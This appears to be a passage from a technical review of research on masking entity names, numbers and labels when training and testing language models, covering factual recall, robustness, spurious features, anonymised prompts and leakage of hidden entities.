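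Masking raised the score on all five tests with evidence, for every model size and corpus, although the smallest model gained only 0.1 points on Natural Questions. As intended, it also removed nearly all factual recall. The masked model scored 3.9 on LAMA without evidence, compared with 34.7 for the standard model. The masked model is therefore of little use for factual questions unless something else supplies the facts. It may also lack background knowledge that helps interpret evidence, such as the fact that Sony Music is a record label.

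The gain on FEVER differs from the result for BERT, whose performance fell slightly with masking on the same dataset. Although the models and measures are not the same, this supports the idea that a model has to learn to read placeholders before masking can help it.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training, because the masked models were also fine-tuned and tested on masked text. Hiding names at those two stages could help by itself. Fine-tuning and testing a standard model on masked text would separate the effects, but Cohen and colleagues report no such baseline.

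When a masked model was tested on text with the real names restored, its F1 on FEVER fell from 93.8 to 89.6, which is still above the 82.7 to 87.5 that the standard models scored. This suggests that part of the gain comes from pre-training and part from masking the test input as well. But this experiment's scores are hard to reconcile with the main results. The masked model has an accuracy of 69.2 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, while no model in the main results scored above 48.3.

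The improvement on questions with no names is more surprising. Masking leaves a question like "How do you show that you are agreeing with someone?" unchanged, yet the masked 1.7-billion-parameter model gained 5.0 points on CommonsenseQA and 5.7 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Cohen and colleagues think masked pre-training encourages reasoning from context. Alternatively, a small model may learn general patterns better if it doesn't have to store facts about names. Such similar gains on nearly every benchmark need replication, especially as the tables don't report variation between training runs. On SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, the 1-billion-parameter Llama gained only 1.4 points on average, and its score on recognising word senses fell by 2.4.

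All these benchmarks are in-distribution tests, because the fine-tuning and test examples come from the same datasets. They show that the masked models use evidence better under familiar conditions, but not whether that improvement holds for new kinds of questions or documents.

### When the evidence is incomplete

In practice, a search system often has to find the evidence, and it may fail. Cohen and colleagues tested this setting with the 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens, giving them the top five Wikipedia passages from a keyword search. The masked model scored 44.9 on Natural Questions, compared with 35.7 for the standard model. It also scored higher on TriviaQA (63.4 compared with 52.8) and FEVER (84.2 compared with 79.6). The paper reports a relative improvement of 20 to 25% across all datasets, but the improvement on FEVER is only 6%.

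The masked model also declined to answer more often, for example on 19% of Natural Questions, compared with 11% for the standard model. When the models could choose whether to search, the masked model searched on 56% of these questions and the standard model on 41%. The evidence didn't support 13.2% of the masked model's answers, compared with 21.5% of the standard model's.

The masked model's lead was largest when the search had missed the passage containing the answer, with an F1 of 62.7 compared with 54.3 for the standard model. The lead was only 3.3 points when the search had found the passage. This is surprising because the masked model has almost no factual memory to use in place of the missing passage. The paper doesn't name the dataset, but it is probably FEVER, the only one of the three whose overall scores lie between the scores for found and missed passages for both models. On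 FEVER, the correct answer is often "not enough info" when there is no evidence, so a model that gives this answer more readily would do better on those claims.

In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that Taylor Swift wrote a song about artificial intelligence, which no sentence in Wikipedia supports or refutes. The standard model answered "false", while the masked model, which received only "PERSON467 wrote a song about artificial intelligence", correctly answered "not enough information".

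Cohen and colleagues also deliberately damaged the evidence. With complete evidence, the masked model scored 92.0 and the standard model 91.2. Cutting the evidence short lowered these scores to 86.1 and 82.3, and adding irrelevant or misleading sentences lowered them to 82.6 and 78.5. The masked model lost fewer points in both cases, but it still lost 9.4 when irrelevant or misleading sentences were added.

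### Does losing facts cause the gain?

Cohen and colleagues' explanation is that a model has to rely on the text if it can't recall facts. Their ablations provide a partial test of this. In the next table, "with evidence" is the average over LAMA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and FEVER, and "without evidence" is the average over LAMA and SQuAD.

| Pre-training | With evidence | Common sense | Without evidence |
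|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 43.1 | 55.6 | 34.1 |
| Half of the detected names masked | 44.5 | 55.9 | 20.9 |
| Three quarters masked | 47.3 | 58.4 | 9.0 |
| All detected names masked | 48.1 | 60.8 | 2.9 |
| Random words masked at the same rate | 44.0 | 56.2 | 28.7 |
| Original text first, then masked text | 46.8 | 58.9 | 28.5 |

The averages with evidence don't match the separate scores, which average 50.6 for the original text and 55.6 for full masking. The difference is 5.0 points either way, so the comparison may still be sound.

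Masking more names lowers recall and raises the scores with evidence, as the explanation predicts. The last row fits the explanation less well. A model trained first on ordinary text and then on masked text gained 3.7 of the 5.0 points but kept most of its factual recall. Masking half of the names from the start removed far more recall and gained only 1.4 points. The gain may therefore depend less on forgetting facts than on training on fully masked text, which the test also uses. Additional training may also have helped the model in the last row.

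Few organisations can afford to pre-train a large model from scratch, but further training on masked text provided about three quarters of the benefit with less than a fifth of the loss in recall. Nobody has yet shown that this holds for a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

Replacing names with random names of the same type helped much less than replacing them with placeholders. With retrieved evidence, random names raised the score on Natural Questions from 35.7 to 38.1, while placeholders raised it to 44.9. The pattern is reversed in relation extraction, where training on substituted names produced some of the largest gains. One difference is that a relation label stays correct after a substitution, whereas a model in pre-training learns to predict the altered text. If "Chicago" replaces "Seattle" in Bill's biography, for example, the model learns a false fact. Cohen and colleagues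 don't say whether they replaced each name consistently throughout a document. If they didn't, the substitution would have broken the links between sentences that their placeholders preserve.

### Replacing numbers with symbols

A number in an arithmetic problem is easier to hide than a name, because the method of solution usually doesn't depend on its value and a program can put the value back at the end. Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, trained models to solve school mathematics problems in this way. For a problem like "Li is 12 and Jung is 2 years older. How old is Jung?", the method has four steps:

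1. A language model replaces the numbers with symbols, which gives "Li is [in0] and Jung is [in1] years older", and records that in0 = 12 and in1 = 2.
2. The model in training works out the answer in symbols and writes the equation in0 + in1 = out0.
3. A script extracts the equations from the model's answer.
4. An equation solver inserts the numbers and gets 14.

The names Li and Jung stay in the text. Only the numbers are hidden, in training as well as in use.

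The training problems come from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrote the solutions in symbols, and Gao and colleagues kept the 6,386 of 7,473 that still led to the right answer. The rewriting also made each solution begin with a list of smaller questions and quote the relevant facts before answering each one. Any improvement could therefore come from the symbols or the more careful format.

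The model first learns to imitate these solutions and then continues with reinforcement learning, in which it generates 16 answers to each problem and training makes the better ones more likely. An answer earns 2.5 points if it leads to the correct number, and up to 1.5 more if its equations resemble the reference solution:

*r* = 1.5 × (1 − *d* / *n*).

Here *d* is the number of symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn one set of equations into the other, and *n* is the length of the longer set. The reference for Jung's age, in0 + in1 = out0, has five symbols. An answer with a minus sign in place of the plus needs one replacement, so it scores 1.5 × (1 − 1/5) = 1.2 points, while a perfect answer scores 4.0.

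The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If eight correct answers get 4.0 and eight wrong ones get 1.2, the mean is 2.6 and the standard deviation is 1.4, so the correct answers end up with +1 and the wrong ones with −1. The partial reward matters most when all 16 answers are wrong, because the closest ones still get higher rewards than the rest.

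#### Accuracy when names and numbers change

GSM-Symbolic tests whether a model can still solve a familiar problem after its details change. It turns 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and fills each one 50 times with new names, new numbers or both. Gao and colleagues also used GSM-Plus, which, among other changes, adds an irrelevant fact to each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. These are accuracies for the smallest and the strongest model they tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

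| Method | 0.5B, original 100 | 0.5B, names and numbers changed | 0.5B, irrelevant fact added | 7B, original 100 | 7B, names and numbers changed | 7B, irrelevant fact added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 38.0 | 34.0 | 22.7 | 95.0 | 87.7 | 76.3 |
| Training on ordinary solutions | 35.0 | 32.3 | 15.2 | 96.0 | 88.1 | 81.5 |
| Training on symbols, ordinary format | 42.0 | 42.6 | 23.6 | 89.0 | 88.1 | 66.8 |
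| AbstRaL (symbols and new format) | 44.0 | 44.6 | 36.5 | 91.0 | 90.2 | 82.3 |

After AbstRaL, both models did about as well on the changed problems as on the originals. The small model clearly improved, since it also solved more of the original problems. The large model became more stable partly because it got worse on the originals. It scored 91.0 on them, 5 points less than after training on ordinary solutions, and gained only 2.1 points on the changed versions. The full GSM8K test set shows a similar loss, from 93.4 to 89.2.

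Gao and colleagues suggest that the other methods' high scores on the originals reflect overfitting, because these models may have seen the test problems in earlier training. That is plausible for a public dataset from 2021, but it doesn't explain the whole loss. They checked 35 problems that the large model solved with worked examples in the prompt but missed after AbstRaL, and every error came from misunderstanding the problem. In one case, the model read "go up to" as "go up by".

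Changing the names reduced accuracy much less than changing the numbers. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B solved 87.0% of the original problems, 87.5% with new names, 84.4% with new numbers and 82.4% with both. Masking the names would have corrected little in this model. With AbstRaL, it scored between 86.2% and 87.0% on all four versions.

#### Separating the symbols from the format

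The third row of the table combines the symbols with the ordinary solution format, which gives a rough measure of how much each part contributes. For the small model on changed problems, adding symbols to ordinary solutions raised the score by 10.3 points, and the new format raised it by another 2.0. For the large model, symbols added nothing and the format added 2.1 points.

The new format mattered more when problems contained an irrelevant fact. The large model trained on symbols scored 66.8 without the format, 14.7 points lower than when trained on ordinary solutions, and 82.3 with the format. Masking the numbers apparently made the large model more likely to use an irrelevant number, and the new format corrected this by making the model select the relevant facts at each step.

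Even the effect of the symbols is uncertain, because training on symbols also used the extra reward for matching equations, while training on ordinary solutions rewarded only the final answer. Without the extra reward, AbstRaL scored 37.6 with the small model and 83.2 with the large one on changed problems. So when both kinds of training rewarded only the final answer, symbols and the new format together raised the small model's score by 5.3 points and lowered the large model's by 4.9. Accuracy fell by only 1.0 points or less when the model itself had to do the work of the equation solver and the other external programs.

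Gao and colleagues also found improvements on tests that don't use the symbolic method. The large model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 43.7 to 54.8, although most of its other gains were below one point. They didn't repeat these tests with symbols alone, so the improvement could have come from the format or the reinforcement learning.

Hiding the numbers works only if the solution method doesn't depend on them. Suppose a shop charges for delivery on orders under 50 dollars. A model given only the placeholder in0 for the order total can't determine whether to add the charge, so it would have to write a conditional rule instead of a simple equation.

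### Dropping type labels at random

Type dropout is a lighter intervention, because it leaves the names visible and omits only the entity types from some training examples. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, used it to fine-tune five generative models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters for relation extraction. When a dataset supplies types, the prompt includes them next to the names, as in "Avinor [ORG]". During training, Christou and Tsoumakas omitted the types from 20% of such examples to let the models use types where they are available without depending on them.

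Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best fine-tuned model with fewer than a billion parameters, had an average F1 of 82.8 on seven general datasets, compared with 69.3 for GPT-5.4 without any task-specific training. This comparison shows the value of fine-tuning. The results don't show whether type dropout helped, hurt or had no effect, because all 30 combinations of model, training data and prompt style in the study used the same dropout rule.

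The benefit of dropping types from 20% of the examples that have them may be hard to detect in this training mixture. Only three of the seven general datasets supply types, and they account for about 43% of the available training examples. Most examples would therefore lack types even without dropout, and dropout would remove types from only about another 9%. It could still matter because the model would train on the same kinds of sentences and relations with and without types. The TACRED score can't be used to judge this, because Christou and Tsoumakas left out that dataset's types altogether.

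The test prompts included every available type, so the results don't directly show whether a model works well when types are missing. A direct test would train the same model with types always shown, sometimes omitted and never shown, and then test each version with and without them. Each version would need several training runs, rather than the single run per configuration that Christou and Tsoumakas used.

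Dropout also may not remove a type shortcut. The types are still present in 80% of the typed examples, so a model can learn to guess "city of birth" from PERSON and CITY when they appear, and to read the sentence only when they don't. Dropout could therefore make a model robust to missing types without teaching it to ignore misleading ones.

### Dropping relation labels at random

In *GLiREL*, Boylan, Hokamp and Gholipour Ghalandari (2025) found that randomly omitting a different kind of label, relation labels, can help on one dataset and do harm on another. GLiREL is an encoder rather than a generative model. It receives a list of possible relations along with the text and scores every pair of entities against every relation on the list, so it can recognise relations for which it had no training examples. During training, Boylan and colleagues shuffled the list and randomly left out some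 relations so that the model would learn to handle lists of different lengths.

Boylan and colleagues tested leaving out relations on two datasets, with 15 relations that the model had not seen in training. This improved the results on Wiki-ZSL and worsened them on FewRel. They suggest that Wiki-ZSL requires more generalisation because its texts contain two pairs of entities on average and as many as 12. FewRel has exactly one pair in each text, so the omissions may only have added noise. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it separately.

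GLiREL's method hides possible answers, while type dropout hides evidence about the entities, so GLiREL's results can't be used to predict the effect of type dropout. They do show that random omission doesn't always help, even when the reason for using it seems sound.

The gain on Wiki-ZSL is also weak evidence of better reading, because the dataset takes its labels from Wikidata without checking that the text supports them. Boylan and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a band that recorded in Memphis with the producer Jim Dickinson. The dataset labels the relation between Dickinson and Memphis as "place of death", which the sentence doesn't mention. A model can't infer this label from the text alone, but it could produce it from stored knowledge of where Dickinson died.

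## How masking fails and how to detect it

Hiding a feature can lower accuracy even when the feature has no bearing on the correct label. Khani and Liang (2020) proved this for a simple kind of model in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. Researchers already knew that accuracy can fall when the remaining features are too noisy to determine the label, or when the removal damages them too. Khani and Liang showed that it can still fall when the remaining features determine the label exactly and the removal leaves them intact.

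### A feature that fills a gap in the training data

Khani and Liang's model is a linear regression with fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. From these, they choose the set with the smallest sum of squares, because earlier research found that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, tends towards the same kind of solution.

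Suppose the correct label is *y* = *z*₁ + *z*₂, and the only training example is *z* = (1, 0), with the label 1. The learner needs a weight of 1 on *z*₁ to fit the label. Any weight on *z*₂ would increase the sum of squared weights without improving the fit, so *z*₂ gets a weight of 0. For a new example *z* = (0, 1), the model predicts 0, but the correct label is 1.

Now we add a spurious feature *s* = *z*₁ + *z*₂, which also equals 1 in the training example. The learner can put a weight of 0.5 on *z*₁ and 0.5 on *s*, which fits the label with a sum of squared weights of 0.5 instead of 1. In the new example *s* is 1, so the model predicts 0.5. If *s* is *z*₁ − *z*₂ instead, the training example is unchanged, so the learner finds the same weights. In the new example *s* is then −1, and the model predicts −0.5.

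| Spurious feature | Prediction for *z* = (0, 1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| *s* = *z*₁ + *z*₂ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| *s* = *z*₁ − *z*₂ | −0.5 | 2.25 |

Removing *s* therefore does harm in one case and helps in the other. The general formula for the weight on *s* is

*w* = *θ*ᵀΠ*β* / (1 + *β*ᵀΠ*β*),

where *θ* contains the true weights, *β* contains the weights that define *s*, and Π keeps only the directions that occur in the training data. Here it gives 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 in both cases.

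In the first case *s* equals the label, but a spurious feature can help even when it differs from the label. If *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂, the model predicts α/2 for the new example, so removing *s* increases the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. The training example is the same for every α, so it can't show whether removing *s* will help.

Something similar could happen with names. Suppose the training sentences about Seattle mostly report births, and none contains the phrase "hails from". A model that has learned to associate Seattle with "city of birth" may get "Bill hails from Seattle" right because of the name, and "Bill flew to Seattle" wrong for the same reason. Whether hiding the name raises or lowers accuracy then depends on which kind of sentence is more common in the test. The comparison is loose, because in the theory *s* is a function of the other features, while the name of a city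 doesn't follow from the words around it.

Khani and Liang also prove that the relationship between a spurious feature and the label is not enough to predict the effect of removing the feature. Even if the feature and label are independent in both training and test data, removing the feature can raise or lower the error, depending on the other features. So balancing a dataset, as some researchers have done with identity terms in toxic comments, doesn't guarantee that a model will do better without those terms.

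### The experiment on toxic comments

To test removal on real text, Khani and Liang took about 11,000 Wikipedia comments containing at least one of 17 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Chinese". They trained a logistic regression on weighted word counts from 500 of these comments. The masked version replaced every identity term with the same token. These are average accuracies over 50 runs:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the worst choice of identity term |
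|---|---|---|
| Identity terms visible | 90.1 | 74.9 |
| Identity terms hidden | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Identity terms hidden, with robust self-training | 89.6 | 89.6 |

In the last column, a comment counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly whichever identity term it contains. Masking lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.1 points but raised accuracy on this stricter measure by 14.1 points. A masked model's score on the stricter measure can't fall below its ordinary accuracy, because the identity term is hidden from it.

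Masking reduced performance only slightly on average, but its effect on particular groups was large. Among comments containing "gay", it raised accuracy by 19 points on harmless comments and lowered it by 40 points on toxic ones. Across the 17 terms, the largest difference in accuracy between groups shrank from 70.1 points to 28.4 for toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 for harmless ones.

This experiment only weakly supports the theory, because the mask also removed evidence. Khani and Liang found comments whose toxicity depends on which group they mention, and doubtful labels, such as "username is gay" being labeled toxic. A model that sees the terms can learn to reproduce such labels.

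They also tested pairs of handwritten digits, where the label is the left digit and the two digits match 90% of the time. Withholding the label of the right digit lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching pairs but rose from 53.4% to 64.1% on non-matching pairs. If the right digit were random, only 10% of pairs would match, and with the same accuracy on each group, overall accuracy would be 57.7% with the extra label and 67.2% without it. The overall loss therefore depends on the test set having the same shortcut as the training set. The loss also shrank as the amount of training data grew, which fits the theory, because more data leave fewer gaps for a spurious feature to fill.

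### Reliance can move to another shortcut

Hiding one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. In the example with a single training case, suppose two spurious features both equal 1. The learner then gives a weight of 1/3 to each of them and to *z*₁. If a mask hides one of the spurious features, the weight on the other rises to 1/2, and the model becomes more sensitive to changes in it.

Khani and Liang looked for this effect in photographs of celebrities. Their model predicts whether a person is wearing lipstick, and receives hair colour and earrings as extra features. Without hair colour, its accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.5%, and its accuracy with the worst choice of the earrings feature fell from 68.5% to 66.7%. The gap between the two measures grew by only 1.4 points, so the shift was real but small. (The results table calls the remaining feature "necklace", but its figures match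 those of the earlier experiment with earrings.)

*Bias in Bios* (2019) studied models that predict a person's occupation from an online biography. After the researchers deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles like "Mr", a neural model gave more attention to the word "women", possibly because it had switched to a remaining gender cue. Attention to a word doesn't prove that the model relies on it, but differences in accuracy between men and women also remained large for some occupations. Still, the deletion generally reduced these differences and left overall accuracy about the same.

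In relation extraction, a model trained with names like "Seattle" masked might rely more on the type CITY. One way to test this is to swap the types in the inputs to this model and to one trained without masking, then compare how often their predictions change. The test works only if the swap leaves the correct relation unchanged.

### Robust self-training

Khani and Liang's remedy is to let a model with the spurious feature teach one without it. It has three steps:

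1. Train a model on the labelled examples with the spurious feature visible.
2. Use this model to label a large set of unlabelled examples.
3. Train a second model on both sets with the spurious feature hidden.

When *s* = *z*₁ + *z*₂, the first model labels the example (0, 1) as 0.5. From this label, the second model learns a weight of 0.5 for *z*₂, and makes the same predictions as the first without using *s*. But when *s* = *z*₁ − *z*₂, the first model wrongly labels the example as −0.5, and the second model learns that prediction too. Self-training protects the second model from later changes in *s*, but can pass on mistakes that the first model made because of *s*.

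Self-training recovered 0.6 of the 1.1 points lost to masking on the toxic comments, and the whole loss on the digits. Khani and Liang say the gain on the comments is not large, and think that unlabelled data can't recover the part of the loss that comes from missing evidence. The method is similar to the one in the fact verification experiments, where a masked student model learned from an unmasked teacher. An unmasked model's predictions may therefore be useful in training even when the final model must not see names.

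### Evidence lost in anonymised prompts

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück et al., 2026) tested five language models from 2024 on 11 benchmarks. An anonymisation tool replaced names and other identifying details in the prompts with numbered placeholders, and a program restored the originals in the answers before scoring. The study masked text only when the models were used, not during training, so its results combine the effect of losing evidence with the effect of giving masked text to models trained on unmasked text. They don't show how a model trained on masked text would perform.

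These are scores before and after masking, on a scale of 0 to 100, for six of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Teuken 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (answers from retrieved documents) | 80 → 32 | 53 → 31 | 69 → 34 | 63 → 39 | 82 → 38 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 63 → 55 | 21 → 18 | 47 → 42 | 55 → 49 | 71 → 61 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 88 → 83 | 37 → 34 | 91 → 88 | 94 → 87 | 87 → 83 |
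| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 70 → 70 | 52 → 54 | 63 → 62 | 62 → 59 | 75 → 73 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | 74 → 72 | 30 → 29 | 66 → 64 | 76 → 76 | 72 → 70 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 61 → 60 | 45 → 51 | 70 → 78 | 67 → 68 | 69 → 74 |

Scores on RGB fell by 22 to 48 points, while scores on MUSR and EQ-Bench barely changed. Deußer and colleagues point out that RGB and MUSR both have long inputs with many mentions, so the number of mentions can't explain the difference. But an RGB input contains about 35 different entities on average, compared with about nine in MUSR, so a model has many more placeholders to distinguish in RGB.

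The drop on RGB also contrasts with the results of Cohen and colleagues, whose masked model had learned to read placeholders in training and answered questions from retrieved passages better than the standard model. The two studies used different models and questions, but the contrast suggests that much of the drop on RGB comes from unfamiliar input and might disappear with masked training.

Deußer and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that more capable models depend more on names. Masking lowered Qwen's average score by 6.9 points and Teuken's by only 2.3, but Teuken's average was lower to begin with, and it scored zero on one benchmark even before masking. As a share of the original average, Qwen lost about 10% and Teuken about 8%.

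#### Questions that masking made unanswerable

Individual questions show the loss of evidence more clearly than the scores do. One asks when a solar eclipse occurs. After "Earth" and "Sun" became LOC-1 and LOC-2, the correct option was "the Moon blocks the LOC-1 from the LOC-2", but the model chose "LOC-1's shadow falls on the LOC-2". The tool had left "Moon" visible, and a reader who guesses that the placeholders are the Earth and the Sun can still find the right option, which is correct whichever placeholder stands for the Earth. Deußer and colleagues nevertheless use this example to show that masking can make it impossible to find the answer.

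Two other questions became unanswerable. One asks which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science, with "Europe" replaced by LOC-4. The other gives yesterday's and today's price of a euro in dollars and asks what has happened to the currencies. With both prices hidden, nobody can tell whether the euro rose or fell. Training on masked text could not restore this information, so such examples are also useful evidence about masking during training.

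Masking can also raise a score by accident. In one medical question, the tool replaced three of the four options with placeholders. The model chose the only readable option, and the scoring program marked it correct, although the answer key gives a different one. The improvement of four models on TruthfulQA may be genuine, as Deußer and colleagues suggest, but confirming it would require reading the changed answers.

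The type of placeholder also affects performance. On MUSR, GPT-4o mini scored 70 with numbered placeholders, 58 with category labels like [CITY] and 52 with a single marker for everything. Category labels and the single marker make different people or places look the same. Telling the model that its prompt was anonymised made no clear difference.

#### The same evidence, read differently

Masking can change how a model interprets evidence that is still in the text. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that lays off 10,000 employees. This is a bad sign for a struggling retailer but can be a good one for a profitable technology company. When the masked text reads "FIRM-1 lays off NUMBER-1 employees", the model can't tell the two situations apart.

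In one experiment, GPT-4o mini read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and estimated the probability of a credit downgrade. Its estimates from the original transcripts predicted downgrades over the next 12 months better than its estimates from masked ones. All the transcripts were newer than the model's training data, so the model is unlikely to have remembered what happened to each company.

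The model also rated ten risk factors and quoted a passage to support each rating. Wu and colleagues attribute about 41% of the loss to evidence disappearing or the model choosing a different passage, and about 59% to the model rating the same passage differently. Peng and colleagues sorted errors by whether the evidence was still there, which could miss this second kind of loss. Wu and colleagues' study also masks text only when the model is used, not during training, so some of the 59% may come from unfamiliar placeholders.

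Wu and colleagues propose a way to find badly affected documents without knowing the outcomes. Let *R* be a document's score from the original text and *A* its score from the masked text, both standardised, and let ρ be their correlation over all documents. Then

*A* = ρ*R* + *u*,

and the size of *u* shows how far the masked score is from the one expected. If ρ is 0.8 and a document has an *R* of 1.5, the expected masked score is 1.2. An actual score of 0.3 leaves a gap of 0.9. Masked scores predicted downgrades less well when this gap was large. In data with a strong shortcut, though, a large gap could also mean that the unmasked model was using the shortcut, so the gap shows which documents to read but not what went wrong.

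### Leakage

A mask can also fail by leaving the shortcut in the input in another form. In the digit experiment, for example, Khani and Liang withheld the label of the right digit but left its image in the input. The model still did 30.7 points better on matching pairs than on the others, apparently because it could read the digit from the image.

The program that finds names will miss some, as it did in the training text for *Knowledgeless Language Models*. The tool used by Deußer and colleagues finds a little over 91% of the details it should hide. If a tool misses each mention with a probability of 9%, independently of the others, a name that occurs five times has a 38% chance of appearing at least once in the masked text. In practice a tool may miss the same name every time, which is worse if that name is a strong shortcut. Replacing a name throughout the original text with another of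 the same type, then masking both versions, can reveal such leaks, because any difference between the two masked texts is information that the mask failed to hide.

In *Bias in Bios*, a classifier could still use words such as "husband" and "mother" to predict a person's gender with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy after the researchers deleted names and pronouns. Guessing would give 50%, because they balanced the sample by gender within each occupation. Without such balancing, occupation is also a clue, and *TaCo* (2023) reports that it predicts gender with 62% accuracy on its own in the full dataset. A test for leakage should therefore compare its accuracy with that of predicting from the label alone.

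A description can identify an entity even when its name is masked. For example, "the Puget Sound city where Boeing was founded" identifies Seattle. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) measured this leakage in financial news in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*. They removed the names of companies and people, stock tickers, dates and price movements, then asked models to pick the company from four candidates in the same sector. Three commercial models were right in 62% to 74% of cases and an open model in 32%, against a baseline of 28%. The same masked text can therefore hide an entity from one model but not from another.

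A model can recognise a company without using what it knows about that company. In the same study, all these models' readings of the news lined up with price changes before the stock market opened but not with changes after it opened. The open model barely recognised the companies but showed the same pattern, so recognition isn't needed to explain it.

Recovering the exact name is much harder than choosing from four candidates. In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) trained a small model to fill in masked details in Wikipedia biographies. It recovered 6% of them from the surrounding text alone, and 80% when it could also search a collection that included the original biography. The 6% figure is only partly reassuring, because a model can still use a shortcut without recovering the exact name if it has learned to associate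 "the Puget Sound city" with "city of birth".

**Placeholders.** A placeholder that repeats for each word of a name, as in the 2017 TACRED model, reveals the name's length. Names of universities are often long, so a model could learn to predict "schools attended" from three placeholders in a row. If a program numbers people in order of appearance, the numbers can also be clues, because PERSON-1 will often be the subject of the article and a high number can only occur in a text that mentions many people. The medical question with one readable option shows that even the choice of what to mask can influence an answer, but nobody seems to have measured how much length and numbering matter in training. Training a model on the placeholders alone would show whether they predict the label better than the types do. Using one token per name and shuffling the numbers would remove both clues.

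### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The masked model does worse, but the gap shrinks with more training data | The hidden feature filled gaps in the data | Train both models on increasing amounts of data; try self-training |
| The masked model fails on sentences that people can't label either | The mask removed evidence | Ask people to label the masked text without seeing the original |
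| The model cites the right passage but draws a different conclusion | The hidden detail was needed to interpret it | Compare ratings and quoted passages for both versions |
| Scores collapse when only the test input is masked | The model has not learned to read placeholders | Mask the training data in the same way and test again |
| Scores are much lower with plain placeholders than with numbered ones | Different entities look the same | Compare both kinds of placeholder on the same examples |
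| Scores rise after masking for no clear reason | Unmasked options or the scoring program favour an answer | Read the answers that changed |
| Average accuracy is stable, but some groups do much worse | Gains and losses cancel out | Report scores by group and label |
| Predictions change more when another attribute changes | The model relies more on a different shortcut | Swap that attribute for both the masked and the unmasked model |
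| Changing a hidden name changes the masked text | The tool missed a mention or tagged it differently | Compare the masked texts before and after the change |
| A model can identify the hidden entity | Descriptions or related words reveal it | Offer similar candidates and compare with a matched baseline |
| Placeholders alone predict the label better than types do | Length or numbering is a clue | Use one token per name, shuffle the numbers and retrain |
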